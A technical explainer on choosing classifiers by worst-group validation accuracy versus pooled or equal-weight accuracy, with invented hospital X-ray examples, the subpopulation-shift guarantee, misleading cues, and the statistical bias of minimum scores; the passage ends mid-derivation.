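# Choosing classifiers by their worst group: does it make them robust to new conditions, compared with ensembling and regularisation?

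## What does it mean to choose a classifier by its worst group?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as X-rays into "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers usually train several, compare them on data held back from training, and keep the one with the highest average accuracy. In worst-group selection, the developer instead divides the held-back data into groups, such as hospitals, regions or classes, scores each classifier on each group separately, and keeps the one whose lowest score is highest. Developers hope that a classifier that does well on every group in familiar data will also do well under new conditions, such as when a hospital buys a different scanner or begins to treat a younger population.

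The procedure divides the data into three parts. The developer fits each model's parameters on the training set, compares the finished models on the validation set, and estimates how the chosen model will perform using the test set, which plays no role in fitting or comparing. The validation score would overstate the chosen model's performance, because the developer picked it for doing well on those examples. Usually all three parts are random splits of data from one source, so the test measures in-distribution performance. Measuring out-of-distribution performance, meaning performance on data from a different source, requires a separate test set, such as one from another hospital or another camera.

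The candidate pool is the set of models being compared. Some may differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Others differ in hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). The pool can also include checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets. For each method, they drew 16 random hyperparameter settings, chose the best on validation data, and retrained the model with that setting using three different seeds. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, used a fixed pool of 64 settings per task. Developers conventionally keep the candidate with the highest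 validation accuracy and discard the rest (*Model soups*, 2022).

A developer may choose among training settings rather than trained models. If they then train a new model with the chosen setting, that model is not the one that was scored, and it may perform worst on a different group.

The best candidate classifiers often have similar average accuracy. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training source. A developer who looks only at the average chooses among these models arbitrarily, yet they can behave very differently in deployment, even if they differ only in random seed.

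Breaking scores down by group reveals some of these differences. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) gives an example from Weibo21, a collection of Chinese social media posts for fake-news detection, grouped by subject. Two detectors of different design averaged 91.58% and 91.63%, but scored 86.96% and 89.66% on their weakest subjects. Another averaged 88.65% but ranged from 97.37% on military posts to 75.00% on science. The average can hide more when the data come from a new source. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for subsets of the new data on which the usual ranking of models breaks down. According to Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the model with the best average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data. Because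 the researchers searched for such subsets on purpose, this range is evidence of how large a hidden failure can get, but little evidence of how often one occurs.

### Three candidates, three winners

An invented example shows how much depends on the way we combine the groups' results. Suppose a validation set holds 2,000 X-rays from four hospitals, which supply 60, 25, 10 and 5% of the images, and there are three models to choose from. All figures are percentages.

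| Model | Hospital 1 (60%) | Hospital 2 (25%) | Hospital 3 (10%) | Hospital 4 (5%) | Pooled accuracy | Equal-weight mean | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 95 | 90 | 50 | 94.05 | 83.25 | 50 |
| B | 93 | 92 | 90 | 85 | 92.05 | 90 | 85 |
| C | 94 | 94 | 96 | 80 | 93.5 | 91 | 80 |

Pooled accuracy counts all images together, and model A scores highest on it, with 1,881 correct answers against 1,870 for C and 1,841 for B. A does no better than chance at Hospital 4, but this barely lowers its pooled accuracy because the hospital contributes only 100 images. C gets 30 more images right than A there, but 48 fewer at Hospital 1. If all four hospitals count equally, C scores highest, at 91%. Yang and colleagues call this mean "adjusted accuracy". Worst-group accuracy counts only each model's lowest accuracy at any hospital, and B scores highest on it, at 85%.

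Moving from pooled accuracy to worst-group accuracy therefore changes two things. Larger groups no longer get more weight, and only the weakest group counts. In the example, choosing B instead of A raises accuracy at the worst hospital by 35 percentage points, from 50% to 85%. Equal weighting alone, which leads to C, already achieves 30 of those 35 points. An experiment that compares worst-group selection only with pooled accuracy could attribute to the minimum a gain that comes mostly from equal weighting. Any such comparison should therefore include the equal-weight mean, which requires no additional measurements.

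### The family of rules

Write $a_g(c)$ for the accuracy of candidate $c$ on group $g$, $w_g$ for that group's share of the validation data, and $m$ for the number of groups. Pooled accuracy and the equal-weight mean are then

$$P(c) = \sum_g w_g\,a_g(c), \qquad \bar a(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_g a_g(c).$$

**Plain minimum.** The simplest worst-group rule chooses the candidate with the largest

$$W(c) = \min_g a_g(c).$$

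*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) connects this quantity with the philosopher John Rawls's max-min criterion, which judges an arrangement by how its worst-off members fare. The formula does not rank models that have the same minimum. Suppose a fourth model, D, scored 95, 94, 85 and 85, and so matched B's minimum. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) breaks such ties by overall error, which would favour D, with a pooled accuracy of 93.25%. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) objects that this drops the concern for disadvantaged groups once the worst group's score is settled, and compares the next-worst groups instead. That rule favours B, whose second-worst group scores 90, compared with 85 for D's.

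A less strict version of the rule averages the scores of the few worst groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) uses the three worst, on the grounds that their mean is less noisy than a single minimum when there are many groups. With only four groups, this average leaves out just one, so it is close to the equal-weight mean. In the hospital example, C wins under this rule by a third of a percentage point.

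**Mean-minimum mixture.** Zaveri tested a score that blends the two quantities:

$$J(c) = (1-\lambda)\,\bar a(c) + \lambda \min_g a_g(c).$$

This score is the equal-weight mean at $\lambda = 0$ and the minimum at $\lambda = 1$. Zaveri set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and later tried 0.25. For the hospitals, B scores $90 - 5\lambda$ and C scores $91 - 11\lambda$, so B overtakes C once $\lambda$ exceeds one sixth. Even a modest weight on the minimum can change which classifier is chosen, partly because the weakest group already lowers the mean.

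**Mean minus standard deviation.** This score, which Zaveri adopted in a later experiment, penalises unevenness in general:

$$R(c) = \bar a(c) - \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_g \big(a_g(c)-\bar a(c)\big)^2}.$$

This score uses every group, so it varies more smoothly than the minimum. But unlike the minimum, it penalises a model for doing unusually well on one group. A model with 80% on three groups and 90% on the fourth scores 78.2. If the fourth group improves to 100%, the score falls to 76.3, although no group has got worse. Diana and colleagues make a related criticism of fairness rules that require equal error rates, which a model may satisfy by doing worse on the easy groups without doing better on the hard ones.

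Under a **floor rule**, the developer sets a minimum accuracy $f$, rejects every candidate with $a_g(c) < f$ on any group, and chooses the survivor with the highest pooled accuracy. Diana and colleagues give a formal counterpart for training, which minimises overall error while keeping every group's error under a bound $\gamma$ (so that $f = 1 - \gamma$). They point out that loosening the bound slightly can greatly reduce overall error. In the example, the winner depends on the developer's choice of $f$. A wins with any floor up to 50%, C with a floor above 50% and up to 80%, and B with one above 80% and up to 85%. Any stricter floor rejects all the candidates.

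The floor rule can keep more than one model. René and Longtin (2024), in *Selecting fitted models under epistemic uncertainty*, recommend a similar scheme for scientific modelling, in which scientists build a large set of candidates, apply a rejection criterion, and keep all that pass so that they can interpret each one individually. Developers can also combine the models that pass. *Morphology-aware deep learning predicts colorectal cancer survival from whole-slide images* (2026) kept a setting only if it reached 0.30 on both sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly identifies), and also met a minimum standard for ranking patients by risk. The study then ranked 50 possible combinations of the settings that passed and chose one with three members. Sensitivity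 and specificity are accuracies on two groups, so this is a floor rule over classes. A coin toss would reach about 0.50 on both, so floors of 0.30 mainly exclude models that put nearly every patient in the same category.

**Shortlist, then worst group.** The last variant first keeps the $K$ candidates with the highest pooled accuracy and then applies a robust score to those alone:

$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c \,\in\, \text{Top}_K(P)} R(c).$$

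Zaveri shortlisted 16 of 64 settings and ranked them by mean minus standard deviation, though the plain minimum could be used instead. The shortlist prevents the robust score from promoting a candidate that does poorly overall. It can also remove the most robust candidate before anyone looks at its group scores, as happens to B when the shortlist has two places.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
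| Plain minimum | 50 | 85 | 80 | B |
| Mean of the three worst groups | 78.3 | 89.0 | 89.3 | C |
| Mixture, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 66.6 | 87.5 | 85.5 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 63.8 | 86.9 | 84.6 | B |
| Floor of 75%, then pooled accuracy | rejected | 92.05 | 93.5 | C |
| Top two by pooled accuracy, then minimum | 50 | not shortlisted | 80 | C |

No rule in the table selects A. Some select B and others select C, which differ by five points on the smallest hospital and by 1.5 points overall. The rules that take pooled accuracy into account all select C.

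**Leave-worst-k-out.** One further criterion shares the pessimism of these rules and none of their machinery. *The leave-worst-k-out criterion for cross validation* (2022) starts from cross-validation, in which a developer repeatedly sets aside part of the data, trains on the remainder and measures the error on the part set aside. Ordinary leave-k-out does this for every possible choice of $k$ data points out of $n$ and averages the errors. Leave-worst-k-out takes the largest error instead:

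$$L_k(c) = \max_{|V| = k} \ \text{error on } V \text{ of } c \text{ trained without } V.$$

The developer then prefers the candidate with the smallest $L_k$. The search runs over splits of the data rather than named groups, and the worst split may leave out $k$ examples that have nothing in common except that the model gets them wrong, including mislabelled ones. If $k$ equals the size of one hospital's data, the search includes the split that leaves out exactly that hospital, so the criterion is at least as pessimistic as a test on that hospital alone. The table of accuracies is not enough to compute $L_k$ for A, B and C, because each split requires training a new model.

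Trying every split is often impractical, since there are 10,626 splits with 24 data points and $k = 4$, and more than eight trillion with 1,000 points and $k = 5$. For linear regression with absolute errors, the paper shows that an optimisation program can find the worst split without trying them all. For other models, it samples splits at random. In two experiments, the criterion was a better measure of generalisation than ordinary leave-k-out and m-fold cross-validation. However, both experiments tested on random portions of the same datasets, so they support using the criterion to guard against overfitting but don't show whether it helps under new conditions.

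### What the rules need

All the group-based rules need a group label on every validation example to compare models, but the finished model doesn't need these labels. Yang and colleagues note that almost all leading methods for protecting weak groups need group-labelled validation data to choose their settings. Where such labels were missing, they used the worst class instead, because every validation example has a class label. Li, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, drop named groups and consider a model's worst performance over all subpopulations of a given size. With named groups, the rule can detect only the weaknesses that the labels separate. If a model fails on images from portable machines, and all four hospitals use a few of them, its accuracy may look even across the hospitals.

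Each group also needs enough examples to measure its accuracy reliably. B's advantage over C at Hospital 4 is five images out of 100, and real groups can be much smaller. In Waterbirds, a widely used set of bird photographs with groups defined by species type and background, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A validation set of 1,200 images with the same mix would contain about 14 from that group, so each error would change the group's accuracy by about seven points. Diana and colleagues show mathematically that the size of the smallest group determines how precisely one can estimate the worst group's error, which makes the minimum accuracy a noisy score.

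Computing group accuracies for existing models takes very little compute. It takes more to estimate how a setting will perform on a domain (a group defined by where the data came from) that was absent from training. Leave-one-domain-out validation does this by training on all source domains except one, scoring on the one left out, and repeating the process for each domain. With three source domains, each candidate needs three training runs, where pooled validation needs one. Zaveri trained each of the 64 settings with three seeds for the pooled score, which makes 192 runs per task. Leave-one-domain-out scores for the 16 shortlisted settings added 144 runs for each task with three source domains and 432 for each task with nine. Without the shortlist, each nine-domain task would have needed 1,728 additional runs. Each leave-one-domain-out run also uses less data and fewer domains than the final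 model will, so the score is for a slightly different model from the one put into use.

Choosing among trained models is only one way to get a robust classifier. Ensembling keeps several models and averages their predictions or puts them to a vote, in the hope that their mistakes will partly cancel. *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023) notes that this requires extra computation for every prediction. Regularisation limits how closely a model fits its data during training. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, and early stopping ends training before the fit becomes too close. Robust training methods change the training objective itself. The best known, Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Zaveri stresses that applying a robust score to finished models is a different procedure from robust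 training, even if both formulas contain a minimum or a maximum over groups. In practice, developers often use the two together. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) proposes a new robust training method and, following earlier work on Group DRO, still picks its settings and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. A result reported for a training method may therefore be partly due to the selection rule used with it.

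## When does weakness on familiar data predict failure under new conditions?

Worst-group selection comes with one guarantee, which applies when the new conditions contain only known groups and differ only in how common each group is. This change is called subpopulation shift. It happens, for example, when Hospital 4 starts to supply twice as many X-rays from the same kinds of patients and the same machines. Adding a fifth hospital, or a new scanner at an existing one, is usually not a subpopulation shift.

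### The guarantee and its price

Suppose group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the new data, with the shares adding up to one. Write $e_g(c) = 1 - a_g(c)$ for the error rate of candidate $c$ on group $g$. Its error rate on the new data is the weighted average of its group error rates, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

$$\text{err}_q(c) = \sum_g q_g\, e_g(c) \;\le\; \max_g e_g(c) = 1 - W(c).$$

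The two sides are equal when all the new data come from the worst group, so no tighter bound holds for every mixture. The candidate with the highest worst-group accuracy $W(c)$ therefore has the smallest worst-case error over all mixtures, which makes it the minimax choice. In the hospital example, B is right on at least 85% of images however the mix changes, compared with 80% for C and 50% for A. The proof uses each model's true accuracy on each group, which a developer can only estimate, and assumes that the images within each hospital do not change.

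To see what this protection costs, let Hospital 4's share $s$ grow while the other three hospitals keep their proportions. On those three together, A averages 96.37%, C 94.21% and B 92.42%. The overall accuracies, in per cent, are then

$$A: 96.37 - 46.37s, \qquad C: 94.21 - 14.21s, \qquad B: 92.42 - 7.42s.$$

| Share of Hospital 4 | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (validation data) | 94.05 | 92.05 | 93.50 | A |
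| 10% | 91.73 | 91.68 | 92.79 | C |
| 25% | 84.78 | 90.57 | 90.66 | C |
| 50% | 73.18 | 88.71 | 87.11 | B |
| 100% | 50 | 85 | 80 | B |

A is best when Hospital 4's share is below about 6.7%, C when it is between there and about 26.4%, and B when it is higher. So a small change in the mix is enough to make C better than A, but B does not become the best choice until Hospital 4's share has grown more than fivefold. A developer confident that the share would stay below a quarter would do better with C.

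The guarantee also concerns a model's accuracy, not its shortfall from the best available model, which decision theorists call regret. Across all possible mixtures, A falls at most 35 points short of the best of the three, B at most 6 (at Hospital 3, where C scores 96%) and C at most 5 (at Hospital 4). A developer who wanted to minimise the largest regret would therefore choose C.

### Cues that vary and cues that do not

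The guarantee doesn't hold outside the mixtures, where whether a weak group predicts failure depends on why the model is weak on that group. One common reason is that the model relies on a misleading cue, which is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose hospitals use portable X-ray machines mainly for their sickest patients. A model could then score well by predicting pneumonia whenever an image comes from a portable machine.

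The accuracy of such a "cue model" at any hospital is the share of images on which the cue points to the right answer. A "lung model" examines the lungs instead and is right 85% of the time everywhere. The invented percentages below compare the two models at three known hospitals of equal size and at a new one that uses portable machines mostly for healthy patients.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Mean | Worst group | New hospital |
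|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung model | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Cue model, cue varies | 95 | 93 | 70 | 86 | 70 | 20 |
| Cue model, cue constant | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 20 |

When the cue's strength varies, the cue model's mean score is one point higher than the lung model's, but worst-group selection picks the lung model and avoids the failure. The guarantee does not cover this case, because the new hospital is not a mixture of the three known ones. The cue model would score at least 70% on any such mixture, but it scores 20% at the new hospital. The gap between groups was a correct sign that the cue model was fragile, but the failure was much worse than the gap suggested.

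When the cue is equally strong at every known hospital, there is no gap. Every rule based on these accuracies favours the cue model. A floor of 90% would exclude only the lung model, and a lower floor would exclude neither.

The guarantee could apply again in the constant-cue case if the developer grouped the images differently. At each hospital, the cue points to the wrong answer on 5% of the images, and the cue model gets all of them wrong. A developer who suspected the cue could put those images in a separate group, where the cue model would score zero. If the images in each group were otherwise like those at the new hospital, the new hospital would be a mixture of the two groups, in proportions of 20 to 80, and the guarantee would apply. Whether new conditions count as a mixture of known groups thus depends partly on how the developer divides the data, and this division requires someone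 to think of the cue first.

A gap does not prove there is a misleading cue either. Hospital 3 might produce blurrier images, which would lower every model's accuracy there. Comparing candidate models on the same group helps separate the two explanations, since a difficult group tends to hurt all the models, while a misleading cue mainly hurts the ones that rely on it.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports a gap of this kind in text classifiers tested for their reliance on a cue about actors. With standard training, accuracy was 87.0% when the cue agreed with the label, 75.9% on clean text and 57.4% when the cue contradicted the label. Invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for relationships that hold across several environments, gave 72.6%, 71.6% and 67.1% in the same conditions. Standard training therefore had a mean accuracy three points higher, but its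 lowest accuracy was almost ten points lower. The researchers built these test conditions around a known cue, and developers often don't have one.

An experiment with coloured digits comes closer to testing the contrast between constant and varying cues. In ColoredMNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit is a cue to its label, and researchers can set the cue's strength and direction separately in each domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) started with two domains in which colour was linked to the label in the same direction and one in which the link was reversed. Existing training methods did poorly on the reversed domain. Adding another domain with the usual link left worst-domain accuracy far below the median, but adding another reversed domain made the gap much smaller. The experiment changed the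 training data rather than the selection rule, but the result suggests that the number of domains matters less than whether the cue behaves differently in some of them.

### Maximin effects

The reasoning behind worst-group selection has an ancestor in statistics. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, consider regression, which predicts a number instead of a category. Each group follows its own linear relationship, $Y = Xb_g + \text{noise}$, and the statistician wants one set of coefficients $\beta$ that works for all of them. In a group with true coefficients $b$, the variance that $\beta$ explains is

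$$V(\beta, b) = 2\beta^\top \Sigma b - \beta^\top \Sigma \beta,$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the predictors vary together. This quantity measures the improvement over always predicting the average outcome, and it is negative when $\beta$ does worse than that. The maximin effects are the coefficients that make the smallest $V$ across groups as large as possible.

For a fixed $\beta$, $V$ is a linear function of $b$ plus a constant, so its minimum over all weighted averages of the groups' coefficients equals its minimum over the groups themselves, as in the mixture bound. Meinshausen and Bühlmann use this equality to prove that the solution is the weighted average closest to zero, with distance measured using $\Sigma$.

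In one of their examples, the first of two independent predictors always has an effect of 1, while the effect $\eta$ of the second varies evenly across groups from −4 to 6. Ordinary regression on the pooled data finds the average coefficients, $(1, 1)$, which explain a variance of $2\eta$, ranging from −8 to 12. The maximin method drops the second predictor, whose effect changes sign, and its coefficients, $(1, 0)$, explain a variance of 1 in every group.

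The method shares the weakness of worst-group selection. Suppose instead that the observed groups cover only values of $\eta$ from 2 to 6. The point closest to zero is then $(1, 2)$, so the method keeps the second predictor at its weakest observed strength. Its explained variance is at least 5 in every observed group, but −19 in a new group where $\eta$ is −4.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also applied the method to exchange rates, using more than half a million one-minute observations to predict movements of the euro against the dollar from 60 recent price changes. Ordinary regression did very well early in the training period, less well later in it, and much worse on data from after it. When they divided the training period into three equal blocks and fitted the maximin coefficients, the predictions were more evenly accurate over time and about as accurate on the later data as in training.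 The example uses one series and one split, so it is more an illustration of the idea than a test.

Worst-group selection is more limited than this method because it can only choose from an existing pool. When the groups' relationships contradict each other strongly enough, the maximin coefficients are all zero, so the method always predicts the average. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat that outcome as a warning that ordinary regression may mislead. Picking the candidate with the highest worst-group accuracy provides no such warning, because some candidate always ranks first, however low its accuracy. Setting a floor on worst-group accuracy at least makes it possible to reject the whole pool.

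### Rejecting is easier than certifying

A group check can be good at identifying fragile models and still be a poor basis for trusting those that pass. Suppose that 30 of 100 candidates are robust, and that 95% of the robust candidates and 50% of the fragile ones pass a floor rule. On average, 28.5 robust and 35 fragile candidates pass, so the share of robust models among them is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.95}{0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.50} \approx 0.45.$$

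Only 1.5 of the 36.5 candidates that the rule rejects are robust. A developer can therefore be about 96% confident that a rejected model is fragile, but only 45% confident that a model that passed is robust. That is still better than the 30% chance for a model picked at random from the original pool.

Most of the uncertainty is about what fraction of the fragile models pass. If only 10% of them passed, about 80% of the survivors would be robust. If they relied on a constant cue and passed as often as the robust ones, the robust share would stay at 30%, the same as before the check. The 45% figure applies to a survivor picked at random, but a floor rule picks the survivor with the highest pooled accuracy. If the misleading cue raises accuracy on familiar data, as it did in the hospital example, the rule favours fragile survivors.

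### Is the most accurate model also the most robust?

These examples depend on a model gaining accuracy on familiar data by relying on something that fails elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) suggested that this seldom matters in practice. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. They rescaled both axes with the probit transform, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100%. On many datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a rising line.

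For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variance in accuracy on a newly collected test set. For 162 satellite-image classifiers, it accounted for 98.4%, even though the out-of-distribution score was accuracy in the worst region. Changing the model size, regularisation or training length moved models along the line.

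If every shift behaved this way, worst-group selection would add nothing, because the best model on familiar data would also be the best elsewhere. But a line through models that range from poor to excellent does not show how a few near-equal candidates will rank, and a developer usually has to choose among such candidates. The study also found clear exceptions. In Camelyon17, a model decides whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the out-of-distribution images come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

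Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of when the line should appear. Two classes form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The shift multiplies the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres by a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, accuracy before and after the shift satisfies

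$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given $\theta$, so the last term nearly vanishes and all classifiers fall on one line. The argument fails if the direction of the shift depends on the classifiers. A reversed cue resembles that case, because models trained on the same data tend to lean on the same cue, and the shift then strikes where they lean.

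Models that do better on familiar data often do better on new data too, but this pattern may reflect which shifts researchers chose to study. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that popular benchmarks show the pattern because their misleading cues do not change in a harmful way, so they do not test the kind of robustness they are meant to measure. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a theoretical condition for a suitable test, which is that the correlation between the cue and the label must reverse, or become sufficiently weak relative to noise, in the new data.

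The result also depends on which models are compared. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, returned to Camelyon17 with ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training. They retrained each network's final layer with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They trained another 24,000 final layers with a method that pushes models to use different features from one another. Among models built from the same network, accuracy at the new hospital often rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and then fell. The fall was obvious among the models trained to use different features but slight among the first 1,000, where it was sometimes visible only in enlarged plots.

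When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the ordinary models trained longest, the inverse pattern disappeared. The remaining models formed a vertical band, with similar in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital. They argue that earlier studies missed inverse patterns because they sampled too narrow a range of models, and some had discarded every model without top in-distribution accuracy before looking. Shortlisting candidates by pooled accuracy is open to the same objection.

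Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, where they used worst-group accuracy as the out-of-distribution measure. On the fifth dataset, hospital readmission records, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy mostly rose together. They suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Under mild shifts the two accuracies rise together, under larger ones they show no clear trend or an inverse one, and under the most severe shifts no model does well. They acknowledge that they cannot say how common inverse patterns are. A developer also cannot usually tell in advance which kind of shift is coming.

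Salaudeen and colleagues looked for failures within the new data. Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models and a table of which new examples each model classifies correctly. It then searches for a subset of those examples, of a given size, on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their in-distribution accuracy. They used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to tune it and 20% to measure the result.

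In the chest X-ray test, the models learned from four collections and classified 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation between performance on familiar data and on the new images was 0.85 over all of these images. On a selected subset of 50,000, it was −0.83, so models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on most of the new images. In a dataset of online comments, the correlation was 0.98 over all 52,823 comments and −0.96 on a subset of 25,000. In PACS, a set of pictures in several artistic styles, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 250 of 3,929 images.

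The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was usually near zero in the subsets of images that models most often misclassified, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The result also held, though less strongly, when the models used for the search and for the final measurement had different architectures. However, the experiment held out models but not images, so it shows that other models share the failure, but not that one could recognise the affected images in advance. The chest X-ray subset differed only modestly from the full set on recorded attributes. For example, 68% of its images carried a label for other pleural conditions (disorders of the lining around the lungs), compared with 61% overall. A developer could hardly have used the available labels to define these images as a group.

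### Do gaps between groups carry over?

The studies above relate overall accuracy on familiar data to accuracy elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested more directly whether differences between groups persist on new data. They trained 3,456 models on one collection of chest X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients by age, sex and race. For each model, they measured the gap in error rates between two groups, such as patients aged 18–40 and 80–100, then measured it again on X-rays from other sources.

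Overall performance carried over well to new data, but the gaps between groups did not carry over reliably. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, models with smaller gaps on familiar data tended to have larger gaps on new data. In 3 others, the correlation between the two gaps was positive but below 0.5. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, to −0.50 for collapsed lungs, grouped by sex and race.

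In one example from the study, a model trained on a different X-ray collection wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate on familiar data. On new data, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. The gap did not show up on familiar data because it came from the change in conditions, which affected the two groups unequally.

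The researchers also compared ways of choosing a model across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and grouping. Choosing the model with the smallest performance gap between groups on familiar data led to larger gaps on new data than choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about patients' demographics. This is evidence against the idea that equal performance across known groups will persist on new data. It does not directly test worst-group selection, because a model that does equally badly on both groups has a small gap but a poor worst-group score.

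*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging result on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. The researchers chose training configurations either on clean images or on three of the four kinds of damage, and tested them on the fourth. In one run, the configuration chosen on clean images had an error rate of 48.9% on noisy images, compared with 21.4% for the one chosen on the other kinds of damage. Oracle selection, which used the noisy images themselves, reached 13.8%. The advantage of choosing on damaged images was smaller when the test images had other kinds of damage, and in a second run there was none for weather effects (12.8% against 12.7%).

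Weakness under mild damage also helped predict weakness under severe damage. Configurations chosen on the mildest level of all four kinds of damage had an error rate of 26.7% on the most severe level, close to the oracle's 26.0%, while those chosen on clean images had 43.1%. Selection on the damaged images used overall performance rather than worst-group performance, so the result supports validating under varied conditions more than choosing by the worst group. It probably worked because different kinds of damage obscure some of the same fine detail, so a model that depends on this detail is weak under several of them. The demographic groups in the X-ray study had no comparable link to the differences between hospitals.

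## How far can a worst-group score be trusted?

Worst-group selection can go wrong in two ways because each group's accuracy is estimated from a limited number of examples. Taking the minimum of these estimates tends to make every candidate look worse than it is, and picking the highest minimum favours candidates whose scores were high by luck.

### The measured minimum is too low

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90% on each of ten groups, and the validation set contains 100 examples from each group. If errors are independent, the measured accuracy on any one group varies around 90% with a standard error of

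$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03,$$

or three percentage points. By chance, some groups will score above 90% and others below, and the minimum is always the unluckiest of the ten. The variation is roughly normal, and the lowest of ten independent normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The expected minimum is therefore

$$90 - 1.54 \times 3 \approx 85.4\%.$$

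An exact binomial calculation gives an average measured worst-group accuracy of 85.2%, almost five points below the true value of 90%.

Dividing the data more finely makes this worse. If the same 1,000 examples came from 20 groups of 50, the expected minimum would be about 82%, because there would be more chances of a low score and each group's score would be noisier. *Stylized Meta-Album* estimates the drop for $m$ groups as $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations. This is a rough approximation for large numbers of groups, and for ten groups it exaggerates the drop, giving an expected minimum of 83.6%.

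The bias can affect selection because it lowers some candidates' scores more than others. Suppose a second model is 95% accurate on nine groups and 86% on the tenth, so its true worst-group accuracy is four points lower than the first model's. The tenth group almost always has the lowest measured accuracy, so chance errors in the other groups rarely affect the minimum, which is about 85.9% on average. The second model's measured worst-group score is therefore slightly higher, on average, than the first model's.

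Measures of the gap between groups have a similar bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that sampling noise inflates the measured variance between groups by the average of their squared standard errors $\sigma_g^2$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_g \sigma_g^2.$$

In the ten-group example, the true variance is zero, but a developer should expect to measure a variance of 9, which is a standard deviation of about three points. This overestimate also affects selection by mean minus standard deviation. The table compares several selection scores for the model whose true accuracy is 90% in every group. The last column gives each score's standard deviation across validation sets.

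| Score | Expected value (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | 90.0 | 0.9 |
| Mixture, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 87.7 | 1.2 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 1.2 |
| Mean of the three worst groups | 86.8 | 1.3 |
| Minimum | 85.4 | 1.8 |

The minimum is almost twice as noisy as the mean, but a real weakness in one group lowers it much more. If the true accuracy on one group fell to 70%, the mean would drop by two points and the minimum by about 15. The minimum is therefore good for detecting a large failure, such as model A's 50% at Hospital 4, but much less reliable for ranking candidates whose worst groups differ by a few points.

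### Luck among the candidates

Now suppose there are 50 candidates, all with a true accuracy of 90% on all ten groups. For one candidate, the probability that every measured accuracy is above some value $x$ is $(1-\Phi(z))^{10}$, where $z = (x-90)/3$ and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If the candidates' errors are independent of one another, the probability that the best of the 50 minimums is no higher than $x$ is

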